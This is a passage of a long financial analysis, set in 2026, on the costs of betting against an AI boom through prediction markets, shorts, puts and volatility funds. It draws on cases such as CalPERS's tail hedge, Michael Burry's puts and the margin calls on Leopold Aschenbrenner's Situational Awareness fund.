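Long-term contracts usually attract little trading, but the 2028 presidential race is a major exception. Evans (2026), in *AOC and Ossoff Overtake Newsom in 2028 Democratic Presidential Nominee Prediction Markets*, reports that by August 2026 traders had exchanged nearly $1.3 billion on Polymarket and $194 million on Kalshi over who would be the Democratic nominee. This contract pays interest on both exchanges, and its candidates have supporters who follow the polls closely. A contract on AI disaster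 would lack such supporters.

The shortage of money matters most for long-running contracts. Asterisk found that heavier trading was associated with more accurate forecasts only in markets that lasted 90 days or more, which made up about a quarter of its sample.

### Contracts on AI and what US law allows

Asterisk counted 2,821 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks, with $3.8 billion in total trading. Its examples include military strikes, measles and bank failures, but no AI disaster. The AI contracts are mostly about which laboratory leads, and Kalshi's run for a week at a time. Interest hardly affects the price of a one-week contract, but that price also gives no information about 2030.

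A Polymarket contract on an AI bust stood at 6% in October 2026. With less than three months to run, the price floor set by interest was about 0.9 cents, so interest explains little of the price. But because the contract is so short, a forecaster who expects the bust in 2028 would lose her stake in December 2026 and have to buy again each year.

A real AI disaster contract would also need settlement terms that sellers trust. The only condition in the 2026 Jesus contract is that the Second Coming occurs by 31 December. Whether AI caused a disaster would be harder to judge, and exchanges make mistakes with simpler questions. One commenter on the LessWrong post cited a multimillion-dollar Polymarket contract on a minerals deal with Ukraine that settled as "yes" although there was no deal. If a seller sees a 2% chance of such a mistake, the lowest price he would accept for a four-year contract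 on an impossible event rises from 14.5 cents to 16.2.

US law further limits which contracts can be offered. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which licenses Kalshi, can bar contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or anything illegal under federal or state law, and it can add similar activities by rule. Deaths as such are not on the list, according to Works in Progress. A contract on an AI-run attack on a power grid could be barred because the attack is a crime, whereas one on a deadly accident might be allowed. An AI bust is not on the list either, but Dechert notes that regulators are also scrutinising contracts on events closely tied to securities and the companies that issue them.

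The list is a poor guide to what people can actually trade. "Gaming" is on it, yet sports dominate Kalshi. War is on it, yet Asterisk found 199 contracts on armed conflict that settle daily or weekly across the two exchanges. (Polymarket built its business on cryptocurrency, outside the US rules.)

The rules are also changing. Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, laid out a new agenda for event contracts in January 2026, according to K&L Gates. Hanania thinks the current administration has let the exchanges operate almost unchecked, while Dechert thinks the CFTC's actions point towards more federal oversight. A four-year contract opened now would outlast this administration, so its buyers and sellers would also be betting on how the next administration treats it.

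## What it costs to bet on a crash while waiting for it

Someone who expects an AI bust can bet against AI companies' shares or the whole stock market without using a prediction market. The economist Tyler Cowen urges people who worry about AI to make such bets. She has to pay for her position until the crash comes, and the amount depends on whether she shorts shares, buys puts or holds a fund that gains when markets become turbulent.

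### Shorting shares

Most large AI companies pay small dividends or none, so a short seller owes the share lender little in dividends. Their shares usually cost well under 1% a year to borrow, although the fee can exceed 20% for a share that many people want to short.

The larger cost is that shares tend to rise. Grilo's fund of global shares historically returned about 5% a year above inflation, which is about 7.5% before subtracting inflation of 2.4%. If a forecaster shorts an index that keeps returning 7.5%, she will owe about twice as much after ten years, counting dividends. If the market then halves, she will have been right about the crash and still have lost about 3%. (A broker who paid her 4% interest on the money from the sale would offset about half of the yearly cost, but small customers often get less.)

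Shorting single companies can lead to larger losses. By 4 November 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had risen about 46% that year and shares in Palantir, a data analysis company, about 157%, according to *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry follows up cryptic AI bubble warning* (Rogelberg, 2025). A forecaster who had shorted $10,000 of each in January would have been down $4,600 on Nvidia and $15,700 on Palantir. Palantir would then have had to fall 61% for her to break even on that short. Her Palantir position would also have grown from $10,000 to $25,700, so the next 10% rise would have cost her $2,570 instead of $1,000.

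### Buying puts

The buyer of a put can lose at most the premium, the price she paid for it. Even if the share price doesn't move, the put loses value as its expiry date approaches. This loss is called time decay.

A put whose fixed selling price is close to the current share price loses value faster as it nears expiry. In the standard theory of option prices, its value is roughly proportional to the square root of the time left, so one that costs $100 with a year to run is worth about $50 with three months left and $29 with one month left, if nothing else changes. A put with a selling price far below the share price loses its value sooner.

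Suppose the forecaster spends $10,000 every January on one-year puts on an index of AI shares. If a crash comes that year, the puts pay $200,000, or 20 to 1, and otherwise they pay nothing. If she put the same money into bonds at 4% instead, she would have about $190,000 after fourteen years and $208,000 after fifteen. The puts therefore leave her better off than the bonds only if the crash comes within fourteen years. A higher yearly chance of a crash makes that more likely but doesn't change the fourteen-year limit.

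| Yearly chance of a crash | Average gain per year, after interest | Average wait | Chance of a crash within 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −$4,400 | 33 years | 35% |
| 5% | −$400 | 20 years | 51% |
| 10% | +$9,600 | 10 years | 77% |

The puts are worth buying only if the yearly chance of a crash is above 5.2%. If the chance were 3%, about a third of forecasters who bought them would still end up ahead, and if it were 10%, almost a quarter would not. One person's profit or loss is therefore weak evidence of whether her estimate was good. She also needs enough money to keep buying puts until the crash comes. A budget of $100,000 would run out after ten years, and even at a yearly chance of 10%, there is a 35% probability that no crash has come by then.

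A long wait should also make her think a crash is less likely. Suppose she starts out thinking the yearly chance is equally likely to be 3% or 10%, an average of 6.5%. A year without a crash is more likely if the true figure is 3%, so her average estimate falls with each one. After ten such years it is 5.25%, just high enough to justify another put. After eleven it is 5.13%, and she should stop buying.

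To make $200,000 from a halving of the index, she would have to short $400,000 worth of shares. A quiet year with a 7.5% return would cost her $30,000, three times as much as the puts. Shorting has an advantage in a slow decline, though. If the index falls 20% a year for three years, it loses almost half its value and the short seller makes a large profit. If the forecaster's puts pay only when the index falls more than 30% within the year, all three expire worthless.

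Puts against a crash are also expensive because investors pay extra for money that arrives in a slump. If a dollar is worth twice as much to them after a crash as it is today, a forecaster who agrees with them about the chance of a crash loses half her premium on average. She expects to profit only if she thinks a crash is more than twice as likely as they do.

### Volatility funds

The VIX is an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, to move over the next month, based on the prices of S&P 500 options. It usually jumps in a crash. Nobody can buy the VIX itself, so volatility funds hold futures, contracts whose value on their final day depends on the level of the VIX.

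In calm times, futures for later months usually cost more than those for earlier months, because their buyers pay extra for protection. Suppose a contract that ends in two months costs 18 and one that ends in one month costs 17. A fund buys the two-month contract. If nothing changes, a month later the fund sells that contract for 17 and buys another two-month contract for 18. It loses 5.6% each month this way, or about half its value in a year.

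VIXM, a fund that holds volatility futures expiring several months ahead, lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years, or about 37% a year. At that rate, the fund would have to quadruple after three years for a buyer to break even. The Covid crash of 2020 lifted VIXM only to its 2017 level, so people who had bought much earlier still lost money. A volatility fund may suit someone who expects a crash within months but doesn't know which companies will suffer most. For someone who expects one by 2030, it is probably the worst of the three trades.

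### A pension fund that stopped paying

The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest US pension fund, bought crash protection and cancelled most of it just before a crash, according to *Calpers Missed a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge* (2020), a Bloomberg article reprinted by Advisor Perspectives. In 2017 CalPERS hired two firms, Universa Investments and LongTail Alpha, to run hedges, which are positions meant to gain when the rest of a portfolio loses. Universa's adviser Nassim Taleb wrote *The Black Swan*, a book about rare and damaging events.

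In the year to June 2019, CalPERS's two hedges, run by Universa and LongTail, reduced the fund's return by about $140 million, or 0.04%. That August a consultant, Andrew Junkin, reminded CalPERS that such strategies do badly in normal markets but might one day be up 1,000%. CalPERS gave Universa notice in October and had closed the position by January. The S&P 500 fell by 34% between 19 February and 23 March 2020, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Empirical Support for Tail Risk Strategies* (2020). The Universa hedge would have paid more than $1 billion. CalPERS kept LongTail's hedge until the end of March and made several hundred million dollars from it.

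In Institutional Investor's *Nation’s Largest Pension Fund Stopped Paying for Crash Insurance — in January*, Ben Meng, the fund's chief investment officer, said the fund dropped the hedges because they cost too much, he could not make them large enough to matter, and he had better alternatives. He warned against judging the decision by what happened next. Unnamed sources in Institutional Investor's *The Inside Story of CalPERS’ Untimely Tail Hedge Unwind* blamed the decision on cost-cutting and a poor understanding of how such hedges work.

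Meng was right that a single crash does not prove the hedges were worth their price. The $1 billion would have covered about seven years of what both hedges cost in 2018–19, and adding LongTail's gain raises that to about ten years. The previous comparable crash was in 2008, more than eleven years earlier. On these rough figures, someone who had paid the 2018–19 cost every year between the two crashes would have nearly broken even.

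He also had a point about the hedge's size. The Universa hedge protected about $5 billion of the $200 billion that CalPERS held in shares. If all those shares had fallen as far as the S&P 500, the fund would have lost $68 billion, and $1 billion from the hedge would have replaced about 1.5% of that. Meng's predecessor had planned to double the programme, but it would still have been small.

In Bloomberg's *Calpers CIO Says His Hedges Worked Better Than Tail-Risk Funds*, Meng said that his alternatives to tail-risk funds had offset $11 billion of losses in March. Naked Capitalism's *Press Ferrets Out More Falsehoods by CalPERS CIO Ben Meng* (2020) includes the reply that those alternatives would have lost about $30 billion the year before. That figure is a rough estimate, and probably counts gains missed in a rising market more than money lost. The comparison is still fair in principle. Holding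 safer assets also has a cost, which is easier to overlook because it isn't billed as a premium.

### Universa against AQR

Universa told its clients that its fund had returned 3,612% in March 2020. That figure became central to a quarrel with AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that had warned that the cost of crash protection reduces long-run returns. Validea's *Black Swan Debate Fueled by AQR and a 3,612% Return* quotes the argument that strategies with the largest gains in crash months probably lose most or all of their capital in good times, "perhaps many times over".

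The 3,612% return overstates what clients gained over the years. Quiver Quantitative's *Universa Investments* explains that Universa calculates returns on the capital its positions require instead of on the assets it manages, which critics call non-standard. In the CalPERS case, a gain of $1 billion at 3,612% implies a stake of about $28 million at the start of the month. CalPERS had spent about $140 million on its two hedges in a single year, and the calculation leaves out those earlier premiums.

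Taleb dismissed AQR's warning, saying that comparing its approach with Universa's was like comparing boxed wine with French Bordeaux. According to AMWatch's *An AQR warning and a 3,612% return*, AQR had tested baskets of puts rather than the portfolio Universa recommends, in which an investor spends a little on protection and can therefore hold more shares. Universa said this mixture had beaten the S&P 500 since March 2008.

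Universa's argument makes sense if the extra shares earn enough to pay for the protection. Dean Curnutt, who designs such strategies, told Bloomberg that protection can cost 0.5% of assets a year. Over the twenty years before the crash, the S&P 500 returned 5.9% a year and US government bonds about 4.6%. An investor would have had to move 38% of her portfolio from bonds to shares to cover that cost, not counting any payout from the protection. Universa's comparison starts six months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and ends during the Covid crash. A record from 2010 to 2019 would have included all the premiums but no comparable crash.

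Financial Advisor's *Black Swan Author Spars With Quant Legend Over Tail Risk Hedges* reports that the dispute led Taleb and AQR's Cliff Asness to trade insults on Twitter in May 2020. Taleb's more substantial complaint was that AQR criticised protection through options without having a better record of reducing risk itself.

AQR's paper *Tail Risk Hedging* compares buying puts with trend following, a strategy that buys what has been rising and sells what has been falling. A trend follower pays no yearly premium and does well in a long decline, but has little time to react to a sudden one. In another study, AQR concluded that buying portfolio insurance through options reduces risk but is not an efficient way to do so. (Each firm makes money from the kind of strategy it defends.)

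AQR's conclusion applies to an investor with no special knowledge of when a crash will come. If a forecaster has good reason to think a crash is three times as likely as other investors believe, she could profit from puts that are a bad buy for a pension fund. But she would lose the same premiums as the fund if she had overestimated her foresight.

### Michael Burry's AI trades

Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, made the best-known recent bets on an AI bust. A November 2025 regulatory filing showed that his fund, Scion Asset Management, held puts on 5 million Palantir shares and 1 million Nvidia shares at the end of September. The filing listed the positions at $912 million and $187 million, and Rogelberg wrote that Scion had bought more than $1 billion in put options.

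These were face values, meaning the market value of the shares that the puts covered. Rim notes in *Michael Burry, of “Big Short” fame, discloses options bets* that such filings omit the main terms of the options. Burry gave the terms of his Palantir puts in a post on X, which Shanthi M (2025) quotes in *‘Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Mocks Media Over His Palantir Short Bet*. He had bought 50,000 contracts, each covering 100 shares, at $1.84 a share, for a total of $9.2 million. The contracts let him sell Palantir at $50 in 2027.

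Palantir was then trading at about $182, so it had to fall by more than 73% for the puts to repay their cost at expiry. If it fell to $25, they would pay $125 million, almost 14 times the premium. An investor who planned to hold them until expiry and considered only that outcome would need to put its chance above 7% to expect a profit. The investor could also sell them earlier at a profit, since a put gains value when a large fall starts to look more likely.

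The premium was about 6% of the $155 million that Scion managed in March 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Investor Michael Burry of ‘Big Short’ fame deregisters Scion Asset Management* (2025). Anyone who mistook the $912 million for the amount spent would have thought Burry had bet almost six times the whole fund.

Scion's registration with the US securities regulator ended on 10 November 2025, so it no longer has to report its holdings. The public now knows Burry's positions only from what he chooses to post on X and in his newsletter, *Cassandra Unchained*. He publishes many of the details for paying subscribers, as in Burry (2026), *MEGA Trading Post/Short Thoughts Mash-Up June 2, 2026*, so he can earn money from his forecasts even when the trades lose.

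Burry's case against the boom rests largely on accounting. Technology companies spread the cost of Nvidia's chips over about six years, while he thinks the chips last two or three. He estimated that companies would understate this expense by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, which would inflate their profits. Even if he was right, he could not know when other investors would start to care.

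Michael Burry's early results were mixed. In February 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Here’s How Michael Burry’s Shorts Are Doing So Far in 2026* (2026) reported that his Nvidia puts, which let him sell at $110 until December 2027, were not doing well. Palantir had dropped to about $127 by April, when Quartz (2026) listed his puts on it as one set at $50 expiring in June 2027 and another at $100 expiring in December 2026. He had renewed and adjusted the Palantir position several times. He also bought more Nvidia puts at $3.30 a share, which let him sell at $115 until January 2027.

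In August Michael Burry bought Nvidia calls, which are options to buy the stock at a fixed price and gain value when the stock rises. Prior (2026), in *Michael Burry Buys (NASDAQ*, describes them as a hedge while he added to his bets against Oracle, Palantir and other companies. Such a hedge reduces losses in a rising market, but he had to pay a second premium for it.

In September he sold his Nvidia and Palantir puts expiring in December 2026 and did not replace them with later ones. According to a Chinese-language report, 龙's *撤退信号？*, he gave time decay as the reason and said he had reduced every position in his portfolio. He kept 2027 puts on Palantir and on QQQ, a fund that tracks the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index. In the same weeks Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered the accounting argument by sharing data showing a 22% rise in the rent for one of the company's older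 chips.

In October Burry moved most of his bets against individual companies into puts on the Nasdaq 100 and on semiconductor funds, according to The Korea Daily's *Michael Burry — 'Big Short' Investor Drops Nasdaq Bear Bet in 2 Weeks* (2026). AI shares fell sharply in the following weeks. When they briefly recovered on 12 November, he called the recovery a trap and doubled his puts. By 24 November he had sold three quarters of his Nvidia puts, all his puts on the semiconductor fund and half of his April 2027 Nasdaq puts, according to 金融界's *“大空头”Burry最新持仓* (2026). The next day he said he had sold the remaining Nasdaq puts and was "almost entirely" betting on rising prices for the time being.

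He held about a quarter of his portfolio in cash, much of it from profits on puts. Outsiders can't calculate his total profit because he does not publish the size of each position. A fair estimate would also subtract the premiums he had paid since autumn 2025. His choice of expiry dates clearly helped, because the 2027 puts still had months to run when the fall came, so he could sell them before time decay took much of their value.

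Burry still thought Nvidia was overpriced, but new bets against it had become expensive. 金融界's *“大空头”突然转向！清仓纳指看跌期权、当前几乎全面做多 英伟达交易计划曝光* (2026) reports that the high VIX had raised the price of puts even on usually steady companies with only loose links to AI. If the price of the forecaster's puts doubled in such a week, they would pay 10 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, and she would need a yearly crash probability of 10.4% to break even. Burry planned to wait until investors were optimistic again and Nvidia was close to $200 a share.

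## How margin calls and withdrawals can end a correct bet

Michael Burry chose when to sell his puts. A trader who borrows or invests for clients may not have that choice, because lenders can demand cash and clients can withdraw their money. Both tend to do so after the price has moved against her, when she may have the most to gain by waiting.

Economists use the term "limits of arbitrage" for the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price. Gromb and Vayanos (2010), in *Limits of Arbitrage*, list four: the risk of the trade, the cost of short selling, limits on borrowing, and limits on the money that clients supply. The last two can force a trader to close a position before it pays off.

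### A certain profit that still needs cash

Arbitrage in the strict sense means buying something in one market and selling the same thing for more in another. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, give the example of a contract to deliver German government bonds. It costs 240,000 Deutschmarks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and puts down 6,500 marks as security. If the contracts are identical, their prices must be equal by the delivery date, so she is certain to make 5,000 marks.

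But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there immediately charges her 5,000 marks. If she can't raise the money, she has to close the trade at a loss. Someone who shorts AI shares may face such demands for years, because shares have no delivery date by which the price must be correct.

### A model with three periods

Shleifer and Vishny modeled a trade that always proves correct in the end. An asset is worth $1, but only professional traders know this until period 3, when everyone learns it. The other buyers are "noise traders", who trade on mistaken beliefs and undervalue the asset. In period 2, they either see their mistake, and the price returns to $1, or become more pessimistic.

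The professionals invest other people's money. Their clients don't understand the strategy, so they judge it by its results and withdraw money after a loss. The funds that remain in period 2 are

F₂ = a × (D₁ × p₂ ÷ p₁ + F₁ − D₁) + (1 − a) × F₁

- F₁ and F₂ are the funds the professionals control in periods 1 and 2, including what they can borrow.
- D₁ is the part of F₁ that they put into the asset in period 1. They keep the rest in cash.
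- p₁ and p₂ are the asset's prices in the two periods.
- a measures how strongly clients react to results.

If the professionals invest everything at the start, their funds shrink under the formula by *a* times their percentage loss. When *a* is 1, clients neither replace the losses nor withdraw money, but at 1.2 they withdraw 20 cents for every dollar lost.

In Shleifer and Vishny's numerical example, F₁ is 20 cents and a is 1.2. There is one unit of the asset, so its price equals the total money spent on it. In period 1 the noise traders spend 70 cents and the professionals spend their 20, so the price is 90 cents. In period 2 the noise traders become more pessimistic and spend only 60 cents. The price is now 60 cents plus F₂, but F₂ also depends on the price. Solving for both gives a price of 76.4 cents and F₂ of 16.4 cents.

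The professionals have lost 3 cents on their holding, and their clients have withdrawn another 0.6 cents. Anyone who buys at 76.4 cents is sure to gain 31% by period 3, compared with 11% for someone who bought at 90. The professionals know this, but they have less money than before and must sell some of the asset to pay their clients. Because of these sales, the price fell by 13.6 cents when noise traders cut their spending by only 10.

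The result depends on how nervous the clients are. The table repeats the calculation for other values of a.

| How clients react | Funds in period 2 | Price in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| They replace every loss (a = 0) | 20 cents | 80 cents |
| They neither add nor withdraw (a = 1) | 17.1 cents | 77.1 cents |
| Shleifer and Vishny's example (a = 1.2) | 16.4 cents | 76.4 cents |
| They withdraw a dollar for every dollar lost (a = 2) | 12 cents | 72 cents |
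| They withdraw two dollars for every dollar lost (a = 3) | Nothing | 60 cents |

In the last row the professionals have no money left when the price is furthest from $1.

They could protect themselves by keeping some cash in period 1. In the example, this makes sense if the chance of deeper gloom is above about 35%. At 50%, they invest 17.4 cents and the first price is 87.4 cents instead of 90. If the gloom deepens, they have 17.7 cents to spend and the price falls only to 77.7 cents. So the fear of later withdrawals makes the first price more wrong, even if nobody ever withdraws.

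Shleifer and Vishny show that professionals who are fully invested when a bad price gets worse must sell if clients withdraw money on top of the losses. They don't claim that nervous clients always make prices worse. If the price recovered in steps, the first gains would attract new money, which the professionals could use to speed up the rest of the recovery.

### The same pressure on a short seller

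A fund that bets on an AI bust shorts an overpriced asset, which makes the problem worse because a short position grows as it loses money.

Suppose a fund has $100 million from clients and shorts a million AI shares at $100 each. Its manager correctly believes they are worth $50. The price first rises to $130, so the fund loses $30 million, and at a = 1.2 clients withdraw another $6 million. The fund now has $64 million and owes shares worth $130 million. To bring the short position back down to the fund's capital, the manager buys back about 508,000 shares at $130, more than half the position.

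The price then falls to $50, as she predicted. The 492,000 shares she is still short earn $39 million. Counting the money withdrawn earlier, the clients have made about 9%. If she had been able to keep the whole position, they would have made 50%.

### Why clients leave, and whether they really do

Clients who withdraw at the worst time can be acting reasonably, since a loss may come from bad luck or bad judgement. Suppose a client thinks a manager is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and that a skilled manager loses 30% in one year out of five, while an unskilled manager does so in two years out of five. After such a loss, the chance that the manager is skilled drops from 50% to 33%. Leaving on that evidence is reasonable, even if the manager's position has never had better prospects.

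There is good evidence that withdrawals move prices. Gromb and Vayanos describe a 2007 study by Coval and Stafford, who looked at the shares sold most heavily each quarter by the tenth of mutual funds with the largest withdrawals. These shares did 7.9% worse than expected over that quarter and the one before. Over the next 18 months they did 9.7% better than expected, so the sales had probably pushed their prices too low. Mutual funds mostly own shares and seldom short them, so the study doesn't measure what happens to a fund that bets on a crash.

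Shleifer and Vishny also describe the fall in American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Investors who specialise in cheap shares bought them as they fell, but the shares kept falling. Many of these investors lost most of the money they managed, and their sales pushed prices down further. Bank shares then did very well, but many of the funds had not lasted long enough to benefit.

The model probably exaggerates, because clients often take time to leave and a fund with many different positions won't lose on all of them at once. Some hedge funds make clients commit their money for one to three years, though Shleifer and Vishny considered this uncommon in 1997 because it can trap clients with a bad manager. Funds with a long record also lose fewer clients after a bad year. These protections don't help much against lenders, who usually want repayment as soon as the collateral's value falls close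 to or below the debt. Shleifer and Vishny expected lenders to cause at least as many forced sales as clients do.

### When a wrong price gets worse

Noise-trader risk is the danger that noise traders will push a wrong price further from its true value before it corrects. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer and two colleagues analysed it in 1990, using a model in which two assets pay identical dividends but noise traders misjudge one of them by an amount that changes unpredictably. Informed investors have short horizons and must eventually sell at the market price, so they hesitate to correct the error even though the dividends carry no risk.

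This risk can make a trade lose money on average even when the forecast behind it is correct. Suppose a forecaster knows that a $100 share will be worth $50 in three years, and shorts it. She can bear a loss of up to $80, so she has to close the position if the price reaches $180. If there is a 25% chance of that happening within the three years, her average gain is 75% × $50 − 25% × $80, or $17.50, compared with $50 if she had unlimited funds. If the chance is above about 38%, she loses money on average.

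Investing over a long horizon would help, but few professionals can do it. Shleifer and Vishny report that buying a broad range of cheap shares beat the S&P 500 in only about 60% of single years, but much more often over five years. A manager whose clients review her every year may reasonably avoid a strategy that trails the index in about four years out of ten.

### What borrowing adds

A fund with $100 million of its own that borrows $300 million and buys $400 million of shares has four times leverage. A 10% fall in the shares costs it $40 million, or 40% of its capital, and a 25% fall leaves it with nothing. Lenders make a margin call well before that. The table shows how far prices can fall before the call if the lender requires the fund's own stake to be at least 20% or 25% of the shares' current value.

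| Leverage | Capital lost in a 10% fall | Fall that triggers a call at 20% | Fall that triggers a call at 25% | Fall that uses up all capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no borrowing) | 10% | None | None | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 37.5% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 30% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 40% | 6.3% | Any fall | 25% |

A fund can stay in business by selling as prices fall, but it then misses part of any recovery. Suppose the fund with four times leverage sells after each 10% fall to bring its leverage back to four. After three such falls it has $21.6 million left, whereas a fund that sold nothing would be bankrupt. If prices then fully recover, it has $54 million of its original $100 million, because it owns far fewer shares.

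The fund's sales can also push the price down and cause the next margin call. After the first 10% fall, the fund has $60 million of capital and $360 million of shares. If the lender requires 20% capital, the fund must sell $60 million of shares. If that sale lowers the price by 5%, the fund loses $15 million on the shares it kept, and the lender can require it to sell another $60 million.

Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen described this loop in 2009, along with a second one that involves lenders. When prices swing wildly, a lender can't easily tell whether the cause is bad news or forced selling, so it asks for more collateral. In the example, raising the requirement from 20% to 25% doubles the first sale from $60 million to $120 million. The larger sale makes prices swing more, which gives other lenders a reason to raise their requirements too.

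The same applies to short positions when prices rise. A fund with $100 million of capital that is short $400 million of shares is bankrupt if they rise 25%. Nvidia's 46% rise between January and early November 2025 would have bankrupted a fund with that position in its shares, even if a bust had come the following week.

### Situational Awareness

The largest recent forced sale involves Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who was optimistic about AI's progress. He was a researcher at OpenAI until 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted very rapid AI progress, and a month later he launched a hedge fund with the same name (Son 2026, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*).

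The fund bought shares in companies that build data centres and make memory chips, and shorted software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit, which Aschenbrenner expected AI to destroy. The Free Press (2026) called this the opposite of a hedge. Normally a short position cushions a fund when its shares fall. Here both halves depended on AI advancing quickly and investors valuing it highly, so when investors lost faith in AI, the fund could lose on both. (At the end of March 2026 the fund also held large puts on chip makers, according to Bankless, but many of those companies' shares then rose sharply.)

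Until July 2026 the bet did extraordinarily well. The table follows $100 that a client invested on 1 January.

| Date in 2026 | Reported result | Value of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| End of June | Up 439% for the year | $539 |
| End of July | Down 67% in the month, up 80% for the year | About $180 |
| End of September | Down 65% for the quarter, up 88.5% for the year | $188.50 |

The first figure comes from The Decoder, and Sen and Saini (2026) took the second from Aschenbrenner's letter to his clients. The third comes from Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). Only people who had been in the fund since January gained 88.5%. Someone who invested $100 at the end of June had $35 three months later.

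In July, investors began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. Four of the fund's largest holdings, Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave, fell by more than 35% that month (Faber, 2026, *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*). The software shares the fund had shorted rose by about 30% in two weeks.

Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, puts the fund's leverage at three to four times. At four times, a 30% fall in everything it owned would have cost 120% of its capital. It probably survived because it sold some shares as prices fell and held part of its money in private companies, mainly the AI developer Anthropic.

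AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026) reports that on Friday 24 July Aschenbrenner suggested to clients that it was a particularly good time to add money. In the following days his banks demanded more collateral. He sold shares to raise it, which pushed their prices down further. Roytburg writes that rival traders had worked out what he owned and were shorting it because they expected him to have to sell. Aschenbrenner compared this to a bank run, "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability".

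He tried to raise cash by selling stakes in private companies, including $3.5 billion of his Anthropic holding, but the deal failed. Before the market opened on Thursday 30 July, the hedge fund Citadel bought most of his listed shares at more than 10% below their market price, and he used the money to repay his lenders. A fund with four times leverage that sells everything at a 10% discount loses 40% of its capital, as much as it would lose if the market fell 10%.

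The fund's assets dropped from a peak of $45 billion to about $10 billion. (These figures don't quite fit the 67% loss, which would have left about $15 billion, so they may come from different dates or count assets differently.)

Nobody can say whether the bet would have paid off if the lenders hadn't closed it. Varun (2026) notes in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* that many of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about AI had come true, including that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget. But a correct forecast of AI progress doesn't guarantee that AI shares are cheap. Nebius fell another 35% in October, which a fund that still had four times leverage might not have survived, so the margin calls may even have saved his clients money.

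The case is still relevant to people who expect a bust, because the lenders were protecting their loans and had no reason to care which way he had bet. Anyone who had shorted AI shares with the same leverage would have faced the same demands earlier in 2026, while those shares were soaring. Lenders also have a recent reason to act quickly. Semafor compares the episode to the 2021 collapse of Archegos, another investment firm that had used borrowed money to bet heavily on a few shares. The lenders that acted more slowly in that case suffered the losses.

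Cliff Asness of AQR, who had argued with Nassim Taleb over crash protection, told The Free Press that the lesson was "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly rule sets the size of a bet so that the bettor's wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. For borrowed investments, the usual version of the rule is

leverage = expected yearly return above the interest rate ÷ volatility²

Volatility is the typical size of a year's price swings. An investor who expects AI shares to beat the interest rate by 40 percentage points a year, with 30% volatility, would choose leverage of 0.40 ÷ 0.30², or 4.4. But if the true figure is 20 points, the formula gives 2.2, and at 4.4 her long-run growth only matches the interest rate, even though she was right that AI shares would beat it. The formula also assumes that she can adjust her position at any moment without moving the price, which Aschenbrenner could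 not do.

Aschenbrenner has since changed his methods. In a letter dated 24 November, he predicted superintelligence in 2028 and wrote that he would accept "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never", according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). His fund has stopped borrowing and suspended short selling, though he expects to short again one day and might borrow again at lower levels. He also expects Nvidia to lose its advantage over its competitors, but can't short its shares while the suspension lasts.

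The fund began buying listed shares again in September. At the end of that month it held more than $440 million of shares in the cloud company SharonAI, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. Those shares fell 58% in October. Aschenbrenner may have sold them before the fall. Even if he hadn't, without borrowed money a total loss would have cost the fund only a few percent of its assets and triggered no margin call.

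### Small positions without borrowed money

A forecaster can avoid most of these dangers by betting small amounts of her own money. She has no clients who might withdraw their money, and if she buys puts or yes/no contracts outright, no lender can close her position. Even a short position is fairly safe if it is small. Suppose she had $100,000 in January 2025 and shorted $5,000 of Palantir. By early November the 157% rise would have cost her $7,850, less than 8% of her wealth, and she could have met any margin call from her savings. Her broker could still have recalled the borrowed shares, but that seldom happens with shares that are easy to borrow.

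Betting small is good advice for someone who wants to profit from an AI bust, but small bets hardly move prices. Shleifer and Vishny doubt that millions of tiny traders, each risking too little to run out of money, could together correct a wrong price. They argue that small traders usually lack the necessary knowledge, and that the few specialists who have it need other people's money to take large positions.

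Twenty million people would have to agree with the forecaster and short $5,000 each to offset $100 billion of mistaken buying. One specialist fund with $25 billion of capital and four times leverage could do it alone, but a 25% rise in the price of the assets it shorted would wipe out its capital.

People who own AI shares can push the price down by selling them, without borrowing anything. Once all the doubters have sold, the price depends on people who still like the shares, and a doubter can affect it only by shorting or buying puts. Puts have some influence because the dealers who sell them often short the shares to protect themselves. But for a put that pays only after a 70% fall, such as Burry's on Palantir, a dealer might short only a few shares for every hundred the put covers.

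Rich investors who don't depend on nervous lenders can also correct a price. Shleifer and Vishny doubted that these investors would act in time, since outsiders rarely know a specialised market well enough. Citadel stepped in within days, which counts against their view, but it demanded a discount of more than 10% on shares that trade every day. A similar buyer might want a larger discount to take over a short position during a boom, because the possible loss on a short has no limit.

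Aschenbrenner's new caution limits how much his views can affect prices. The $10 billion left in his fund could support $40 billion of shares at four times leverage, but only $10 billion without borrowing, however sure he is about 2028.

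## What past bubbles and the 2026 sell-off show about betting against a boom

Hedge funds can sell short, and their managers are among the best-informed investors, so they are better placed than most to profit by betting against an overpriced market. But in the late 1990s, when shares in internet and other technology companies reached prices that only extraordinary growth could have justified, most hedge funds bought them.

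### Hedge funds in the dot-com bubble

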